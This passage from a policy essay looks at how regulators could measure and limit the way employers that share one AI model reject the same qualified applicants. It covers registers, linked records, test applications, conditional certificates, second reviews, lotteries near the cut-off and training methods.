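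Vendors could more easily supply the missing number, because they know how many applications their products assess. A vendor could report in one line the field, the model and its version, and the number of assessments in the past three months. The report would contain no personal data and would take little work to prepare. Employers that build their own tools would have to report separately, with an exemption for firms below a minimum size. Someone would still have to estimate how many applications people assess without AI. If AI products handle only half of the applications in a field, a model that handles 80% of that half handles 40% of all applications.

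### What financial regulators already record

Financial regulators already run a register of this kind. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The register records the supplier, the type of service, the business function that depends on it, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. If the function is critical or important, the firm must also list the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service.

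The firms send their registers to national authorities, which pass them on to the three European supervisory authorities for finance. In November 2025 the European authorities used the data to name 19 suppliers as critical to the whole sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. No single bank could have drawn up that list from its own contracts. The named suppliers now come under direct European oversight.

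The register gives only partial information about which models suppliers use. In the earlier example, 40 mortgage lenders assess applications with the same model. If each lender's software vendor pays the model's provider for access, the provider could appear in all 40 registers as a subcontractor. But the register is designed to identify companies and services, and it has no dedicated field for a model's name or version. If the vendors download a free model and run it themselves, there may be no subcontractor to list, in which case the registers would show no link between the 40 lenders. The register also doesn't record the number of decisions, so it wouldn't show that 700,000 mortgage applications a year depend on the model.

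In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities from the world's largest economies, published a report on how authorities can monitor the use of AI in finance. The report includes indicators for dependence on outside suppliers and for how concentrated and replaceable those suppliers are. Its case study of the generative AI supply chain covers the models as well as the cloud companies that run them. The board doesn't collect the data for these indicators or have the power to demand it. It found that monitoring was still at an early stage, partly because authorities lacked common definitions and comparable data.

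American mortgage reporting comes closer to individual decisions. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most US mortgage lenders have to report each application, its outcome and the name of any automated underwriting system they used to assess it, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. A regulator can therefore calculate the share of applications that went through each system. This shows that a whole industry can report the second kind of data, although lenders only have to name the product, not any model inside it. The records also don't identify applicants well enough for researchers to follow a household from one lender to another.

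### Following people from one employer to the next

A regulator could link employers' records to find out whether they reject the same people. Each employer would use the same secret key to turn an applicant's identity number into a code, so that the same person always gets the same code. It would send the code, the occupation, the date, the result and the model used to a trusted body, such as a national statistics office. That body would match the codes, count the people whom every employer had rejected, publish the totals and delete the codes.

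This method is valuable because it covers real decisions about real people, including the effects of employers' cut-offs and of recruiters who overrule the software. The pymetrics study could follow people in a similar way only because all the employers used the same vendor.

Linking records works well only if nearly every employer takes part. Suppose each person applies to five employers chosen at random. If half of all employers join the scheme, the records will be complete for only 3% of applicants (0.5⁵). If 80% join, they will be complete for 33%. Regulators would learn little from a voluntary scheme, and the employers with the most to hide might not join.

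A mandatory scheme would raise serious privacy concerns. The codes would still count as personal data under EU law, because anyone with the key could link them to people. A leak could reveal who had been looking for a new job. To check whether the overlap was worse for some groups, the statistics office would also need data on characteristics such as ethnicity or disability, which the law protects more strictly. The scheme would probably need its own law limiting who could see the records and for how long.

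Rejections in the linked records aren't always errors. Some applicants lack the necessary skills, and five careful recruiters working separately would all reject them. A regulator could partly distinguish these cases from the model's effect by comparing rejections before and after a vendor changes models. Suppose one of the bookkeeper's vendors switches to the model that the other four already use. If the model is responsible for shared rejections, the vendor's rejections should match those of the other four more closely after the switch. If the applicants' lack of skills is responsible, the switch should make little difference. The comparison would need enough applicants before and after the switch, and it might be distorted by other changes made at the same time, such as a change in the vendor's cut-off.

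### Sending the same application to everyone

Test applications avoid some of these problems. Investigators invent applicants, apply to many employers in each one's name and record the replies. Because they write the CVs, they know which applicants are qualified and don't need anyone's personal data. The experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters shows that the method works on a large scale, but its aim was to measure discrimination by individual companies. An audit of shared failures would instead send every employer applications from the same invented applicants, who would have a wide range of careers.

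A fairly small audit could find a severe problem. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and investigators apply to all five on behalf of 200 invented, qualified applicants, submitting 1,000 applications in total. If all five employers effectively rely on one judgement, about 40 of the 200 will be rejected everywhere. If the employers' errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that none will be rejected by all five.

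A milder overlap is easier to miss. If three of the five employers share a judgement, on average only about 1.6 of the 200 applicants will be rejected by all five, and the audit has a 20% chance of finding none. The investigators would need either many more applicants or CVs designed to expose a particular weakness. For example, they could send pairs of CVs with the same qualifications, one with a conventional career and one with a career like the bookkeeper's.

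Every test application that gets past the software takes up recruiters' time and could displace a real applicant. The method is also harder to use outside hiring. Invented people have no credit history, so most lenders would reject them whichever model the lender used. A false claim for public benefits may be a crime unless the law makes an exception for auditors.

Companies might also learn to recognise the tests. A vendor that serves several employers could easily spot identical CVs sent to them, and a dishonest one could treat suspected test applicants more leniently. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Investigators can vary the names, layout and wording of the CVs, but this can change a model's answers, and the test would then understate how much the employers' decisions overlap.

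It would often be easier to test the products directly. An authority could require ten vendors to run the same 10,000 invented CVs through their tools and return every score. The scores would show which CVs all ten tools reject, at little cost and without taking up recruiters' time. Under the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for technical tests of a high-risk system when its documentation doesn't settle whether there has been a breach, although those rules were not written for joint tests of competing products.

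Such a test would leave out employers' instructions and cut-offs, which can change the result. The authority could ask a sample of employers to run the same CVs through the versions they use. It would still need linked records to find out how many real people resemble the invented applicants and which employers those people apply to.

### Where to begin

The three kinds of data differ greatly in cost, so it would make sense to start with the cheapest, a register of models and assessments, which would need a few lines from each vendor and no personal data. The regulator could then run joint product tests in the markets where one model has a large share, and link people's records only where the tests found many shared rejections. This order would intrude on applicants' privacy only where there was already evidence of a problem, and it would suit an authority with few staff.

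No single EU body can do all of this today. The AI Office can demand information from model providers, while national authorities mostly supervise the vendors of hiring software. Neither has a general power to collect hiring decisions from every employer and match them by applicant. The Office and the national authorities would at least have to share what they know about models and products, and agree on model names so that their lists match.

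Starting with the register, the regulator could also miss biases that different models share. Ten vendors with ten different models would have an index of 1,000, so the regulator would not test their products, even if all ten models had learned to mark down unusual careers, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest is possible. The regulator would therefore also have to test some markets that look diverse, and choose them at random so that vendors couldn't predict which ones.

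## What could a certificate say about effects across many deployments?

With enough data, a regulator could set a limit on shared rejections. Suppose it decides that the employers in a market may together shut out at most 1% of qualified applicants. Whether a model meets this limit depends on how many employers use it.

The five employers' tools each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If three of the tools are built on one model and always agree, applicants face three separate judgements, and all five employers reject the same 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is within the limit. If a fourth employer switches to that model, applicants face only two separate judgements, and the share rises to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A certificate that the model keeps shared rejections below 1% would have been true before the switch and false after it, even though the model hasn't changed.

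The limit has to apply only to qualified applicants. As Bommasani and colleagues note in *Picking on the Same Person*, all employers may be right to reject the same person, such as someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam. The regulator would have to define "qualified" before anyone could certify a model against the limit, and people will disagree about the definition.

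### A statement with conditions

A certificate could still truthfully state how accurate a model must be for a given level of use. The table assumes that each of the other employers' tools wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, independently of the model and of one another.

| Employers sharing the model | Highest error rate that keeps the market within the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| Two of five | Any |
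| Three of five | 25% |
| Four of five | 5% |
| All five | 1% |

If two employers share the model, the market stays within the limit even if the model rejects everyone, because only 0.8% of qualified applicants would be rejected by all three of the other tools. A limit on shared rejections therefore can't replace an ordinary accuracy standard.

For the model with a 20% error rate, the certificate could say that up to three of the five employers can use it, provided that the others use tools with unrelated errors. The provider can test the error rate, but it can't guarantee that no more than three employers will use the model or that the others' tools will have unrelated errors.

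| Design | Who acts | What the finding says | What ends its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate conditional on market share | The provider tests the model, an auditor or authority certifies it, and vendors report how much they use it | The market stays within the limit while the model handles no more than a stated share of decisions | The model's share passes the cap, or the other employers' choices change |
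| Overlap test before release | An independent tester runs the new model alongside those already in use | All the models together failed no more than a stated share of the test cases | Any of the models changes, or another model enters the market |
| Approval of a mix of models | Deployers or a sector body submit the mix, and a regulator approves it | These products, with these settings, stay within the limit | Any deployer changes its product, instructions or cut-off |
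| Supervision of the whole market | A regulator measures outcomes and runs stress tests | The market was within the limit on a given date, and would or would not stay there after stated changes | The next measurement replaces it |

### Capping a model's share

A cap on market share would be fairly easy to check from a register of models. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman proposed a stricter rule that would make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

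But a model can stay within the cap while the market exceeds the limit. Suppose a certificate allows a model to handle up to 60% of decisions, and three of the five employers use it. If the other two each use a different rival model, 0.8% of qualified applicants are rejected by all five employers. If those two use the same rival model, the figure rises to 4%, though the certified model's share is still 60%. The condition would have to cover the whole market, not only the certified model.

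Shares are also an imperfect guide to shared errors, as Bommasani and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

The regulator would also need a rule for the fourth employer that wants the model. Refusing that employer would protect the ones that happened to buy first. Withdrawing the certificate would penalise three employers for a decision they didn't make. A more sensible rule would let the fourth employer buy the model but require extra safeguards once the share passes the cap.

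### Testing for overlap before release

A test of joint errors would measure the problem more directly, because the tester would count the qualified test applicants whom all the models reject. The tester would not have to choose a null model, a choice that Jo and colleagues showed can make excess agreement almost disappear, but would still have to choose the applicants and the models.

The test would favour whichever model arrived first. That model would pass because there would be no earlier model whose faults it could share. An equally accurate model with the same faults would fail if it arrived a year later, while the older one stayed on the market. Testing all the models together each year would be fairer, but a provider could then lose its certificate because of a competitor's release.

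A test of this kind can also misjudge how a market will react. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models chose carriers for shippers. Static audits of how closely the choices agreed overstated the danger, because business was most concentrated at the start, before limited capacity and changing prices spread some of it to other carriers at the shippers' expense. Concentration settled at 2.4 times the level that random choice would produce, and it fell more slowly when prices were slow to adjust. The dominant carrier varied widely from one simulated market to the next, so a single test before release could not have predicted it. The study favours disclosure, especially about carriers' capacity, as a lighter alternative to regulating the models.

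In hiring, wages are the only price that rises when every employer wants the same applicant. Employers who can't fill their jobs may lower their cut-offs, but that does little for someone like the bookkeeper if the shared model scores her far below the cut-offs.

### Approving a mix, or supervising the market

Approving a mix comes closest to what applicants face, because it covers the products, the instructions and the cut-offs together. It suits a single body that controls every decision, such as a benefits agency with several regional offices. The agency could use different models in different offices and send appeals to a model that had not made the original decision.

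Among competitors it would be much harder. If each of five employers changes its product or cut-off once a year, the approval would last about ten weeks on average. The employers would also have to agree on which of them gives up the best model, and competition law restricts such agreements. Bommasani and colleagues point out that competitors must already keep other employment practices separate. For example, they may not fix wages together. A regulator would therefore have to collect the information and make the decision itself.

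If a regulator supervised the whole market, nothing would need to be renewed. The regulator would regularly measure shared rejections and test how plausible changes would affect them, much as central banks test whether banks could survive a recession. A market in which three of five employers share a model would be within the limit, at 0.8%. It would fail a stress test in which a fourth employer adopts the model, which would raise the share to 4%. It would also fail if a faulty update raised the model's error rate from 20% to 30%, because the share would rise to 1.2% (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2).

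Stress tests could cover outages as well as errors. By May 2023, over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues note that a long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

Supervision also has drawbacks. It finds overlap only after the overlap has harmed people, it needs data that are hard to collect, and it gives an employer nothing to check when choosing a product. But the limit applies to a market, and only supervision can track the market as it changes. Conditional certificates would be a useful addition, because the supervisor could use them to identify which changes to watch for.

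### A second look for people the model rejects

If the market breaches the limit, an authority could require that people rejected by a model have another way to be accepted, instead of taking the model out of use.

Suppose all five employers share the model, so 20% of qualified applicants are shut out. Two of the employers then have their own recruiters review everyone the model rejects. If each recruiter wrongly confirms 20% of those rejections, independently of the other, the share of qualified applicants shut out falls to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all five employers instead bought the same backup model, with a 20% error rate unrelated to the first model's, the share would fall only to 4%.

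For an average pymetrics position, a recruiter would have about 1,000 negative recommendations to review, which would take more than 80 hours at five minutes each. An authority could limit the duty of human review to applicants who ask for it, or to markets where a model's share has passed a cap.

The second assessment also has to be independent of the first, so the software should hide the model's score from the recruiter. A second chance lets more unqualified people through. If each of two independent assessments wrongly passes 20% of them, 36% will pass at least one.

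Toups and colleagues call on regulators to create some form of redress for people whom every system fails. If each employer has to offer a review, applicants can request one without proving that other employers also rejected them.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Another remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. Broome thinks that when several people have a claim to something they can't share, fairness requires giving each a chance in keeping with the strength of their claim. If two patients with survival chances of 51% and 49% need the same kidney, always choosing the first gives the second no chance because of a tiny difference.

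A lottery among all patients would sometimes give a kidney to one with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest drawing lots only near the cut-off. With 1,000 applicants for 250 interviews, for example, the top 125 would get an interview automatically. The next 250 would enter a draw for the other 125 places, with better odds for higher scores.

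They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, aiming to give job-search help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter of predictions picked the right people about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. In a separate simulation with more than two decision-makers, the share of people excluded everywhere fell by more than 20%, while expected benefit fell by about 2%.

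That is a good exchange, but a reduction of 20% would not be enough in the five-employer market. If all five employers share a model, they would all still reject the same 16,000 of 100,000 qualified applicants. A draw near the cut-off also leaves out anyone the model has badly misjudged. Each employer must draw separately, because if the vendor drew once and sent the result to all five, the same people would lose everywhere.

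Another version of the lottery is for people who don't resemble anyone in the training data, and the bookkeeper could be one of them. In the Swiss data, it redistributed about 2% of the places among about 20% of the people. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, 200 people would draw for 5 places, so each would have a 1 in 40 chance. Five separate draws would give her about a 12% chance of at least one interview.

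Hedden and Raghavan doubt Broome's principle and suggest that fairness may simply require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. The lottery can also be justified without Broome, because scores close to the cut-off are too uncertain to separate people reliably. Public acceptance may be a bigger obstacle, since *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions. Jain and colleagues themselves rule out randomness for criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant without comparing them to others.

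A shared system could instead favour people whose scores are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan describe a method that adds a bonus to a candidate's score when little is known about similar candidates. In tests on one large company's interview and hiring records, a system of this kind chose a more demographically diverse group than systems that selected by score alone. Employers may not want to take chances on such candidates so that others can learn from the results later, which is a reason for an authority to require all vendors to use the method at the same time.

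### Training models to fail different people

Developers might also be able to reduce the overlap during training. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

What a certificate could say depends partly on why a model fails someone. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the training data, which are fixed by a number called a seed. If a person's result depends mainly on the seed, retraining with new seeds gives that person several separate chances, but new seeds help very little if the dataset is misleading about people like them.

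Cohen and colleagues prove that retraining works when the training method is stable in a particular sense: with the same seed but a different dataset, it nearly always makes the same prediction about a given person. This seems likely to make models more alike, but the stability holds only while the seed stays the same. It means that an accurate method will give the right answer with most seeds on most datasets, so models with fresh seeds are unlikely all to be wrong. For k models trained on one dataset,

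chance that all k models fail a person ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that a single training run produces a model that fails this person, and ρ is the highest chance that two runs with the same seed and different datasets give different results for this person. When q is below one half, the guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developer might have drawn.

Suppose ρ is 1%, so the guarantee holds for at least 90% of datasets. For a person with q = 5%, the chance that five models all fail is at most (0.1 + 0.1)⁵, or 0.03%. For a person with q = 20%, the bound is (0.4 + 0.1)⁵, or about 3%, which is above the regulator's limit. Because q can vary widely between people, a method that is wrong about 20% of people on average could have a q of one half or more for up to 40% of them, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those people.

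The paper also proves that some shared failures cannot be removed without more data. Suppose one in every 1,000 qualified applicants has a certain kind of career. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject such people. Reducing the chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 applicants.

Training each model on its own data is simpler. If each of k models fails a person with probability q, the chance that all of them do is then qᵏ, or 0.03% for five models with q = 20%. Training five models this way takes five times as much data, but Cohen and colleagues conclude that separate data is usually more efficient because stable training needs so many examples. Even with a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it and used twice,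 at least when some rule available to the models fits the data perfectly.

For general-purpose models, the most relevant part is a short appendix on models that share a pretrained component. Suppose that half of all possible base models would cause a vendor's tool to fail the bookkeeper 40% of the time, and the other half never would. If five vendors each start from a separately trained base model, the chance that all five tools fail her is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If they all start from the same base model, the chance is half of 0.4⁵, or 0.5%, which is sixteen times as high. Vendors generally can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a blind spot that comes from the base model.

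These results are mathematical and assume yes-or-no decisions with a fixed right answer, so they don't cover ranking applicants or writing text. They are most useful to a vendor like pymetrics, which trains its own small models and could train a separate version for each customer. To do the same with a large general-purpose model, a provider would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

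### The case for sharing a model

All these remedies make sense only if reducing the overlap does more good than harm. The strongest objection is that the shared model may be much better than the alternatives. For example, the best model might reject 5% of qualified applicants, while every other tool rejects 20% and errs independently.

| Employers using the best model | Qualified applicants shut out everywhere, per 100,000 | Wrong rejections in total |
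|---|---|---|
| Five | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Four | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Three | 200 | 55,000 |

Moving one employer to a worse tool would bring the market down to the 1% limit and spare 4,000 people from being shut out, but it would add 15,000 wrong rejections. That may be worthwhile if a first acceptance matters far more than a second. Moving a second employer would add another 15,000 wrong rejections and spare only 800 more people, which is much harder to defend. If the number of jobs is fixed, even the benefit of the first move could disappear. An authority that insisted on as much variety as possible could therefore do more harm than good. Giving rejected applicants a second look is often better, because every employer can keep the best model.

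A shared model is also easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they depend on many interacting ones. If five employers share a model that gives lower scores to people with career breaks, one correction helps applicants to all five. Toups and colleagues provide evidence that companies seldom fixed the failures they shared with competitors. This supports the argument because those companies were improving separate services, whereas correcting any error in a model that everyone uses removes a shared failure.

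But somebody has to notice the error first, which is hard if no employer hires the people the model rejects. Faulty updates also spread as quickly as corrections. The advantage is therefore greatest where outsiders can test the model and where some rejected people get a second review, which produces evidence of the model's mistakes.

Defenders of shared models also point out that people have prejudices in common. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. The finding that two dermatologists' errors overlapped more than those of two AI models suggests the same thing. The results from the fictitious applications sent to 108 US companies are weak evidence against shared prejudices. This evidence does not show whether human recruiters would shut out fewer people than a shared model, so a regulator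 should test the human process on the same cases as the model before ordering a return to it.

The provider does not control its customers, and it may not know when a fourth employer adopts the model through a vendor. This is a good reason not to hold the provider solely responsible for the overlap, but someone else must then share the responsibility.

### Who should be responsible for the overlap?

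Toups and colleagues observe that no single decision-maker is currently responsible for failures shared by every system, so no one has an incentive to act alone. Making one company fully responsible would not solve this, because no company can see or change the whole market.

A provider can test its model, state the conditions a certificate depends on, and announce new versions. The Code of Practice already asks the largest providers to name conditions that would undermine their risk assessments. A provider could also be required to warn the authority when its sales suggest a condition is about to fail.

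Deployers can report which products they use and offer a second review. Employers should not decide for themselves whether these duties apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that New York's audit law has had limited effect because it lets employers make that decision.

A competition authority may be more useful for telling employers and vendors what they can safely share with a regulator than for dealing with concentration. It can examine a merger between two vendors, and it has a reason to be interested in vendors that employers share. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if competing employers pool data to train a vendor's models, competition in hiring may weaken at applicants' expense. But a large market share is not usually illegal in itself, and a market with many vendors can still shut out the same people.

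That leaves the sector's regulator, which is best placed to set the limit, define who is qualified and order a remedy. It would often need new powers, because discrimination law does not always protect people whom every employer rejects, as Bommasani and colleagues note of the United States.

With those powers, the regulator could let the fourth employer adopt the shared model on condition that one of the four employers has a recruiter review the applicants the model rejects. If the recruiter's errors are independent of the model's and no more frequent, the share of qualified applicants rejected everywhere would fall from 4% back to 0.8%. The regulator would still have to decide who pays for the recruiter. It could reasonably split the cost among all four employers, since they all contribute to the overlap.
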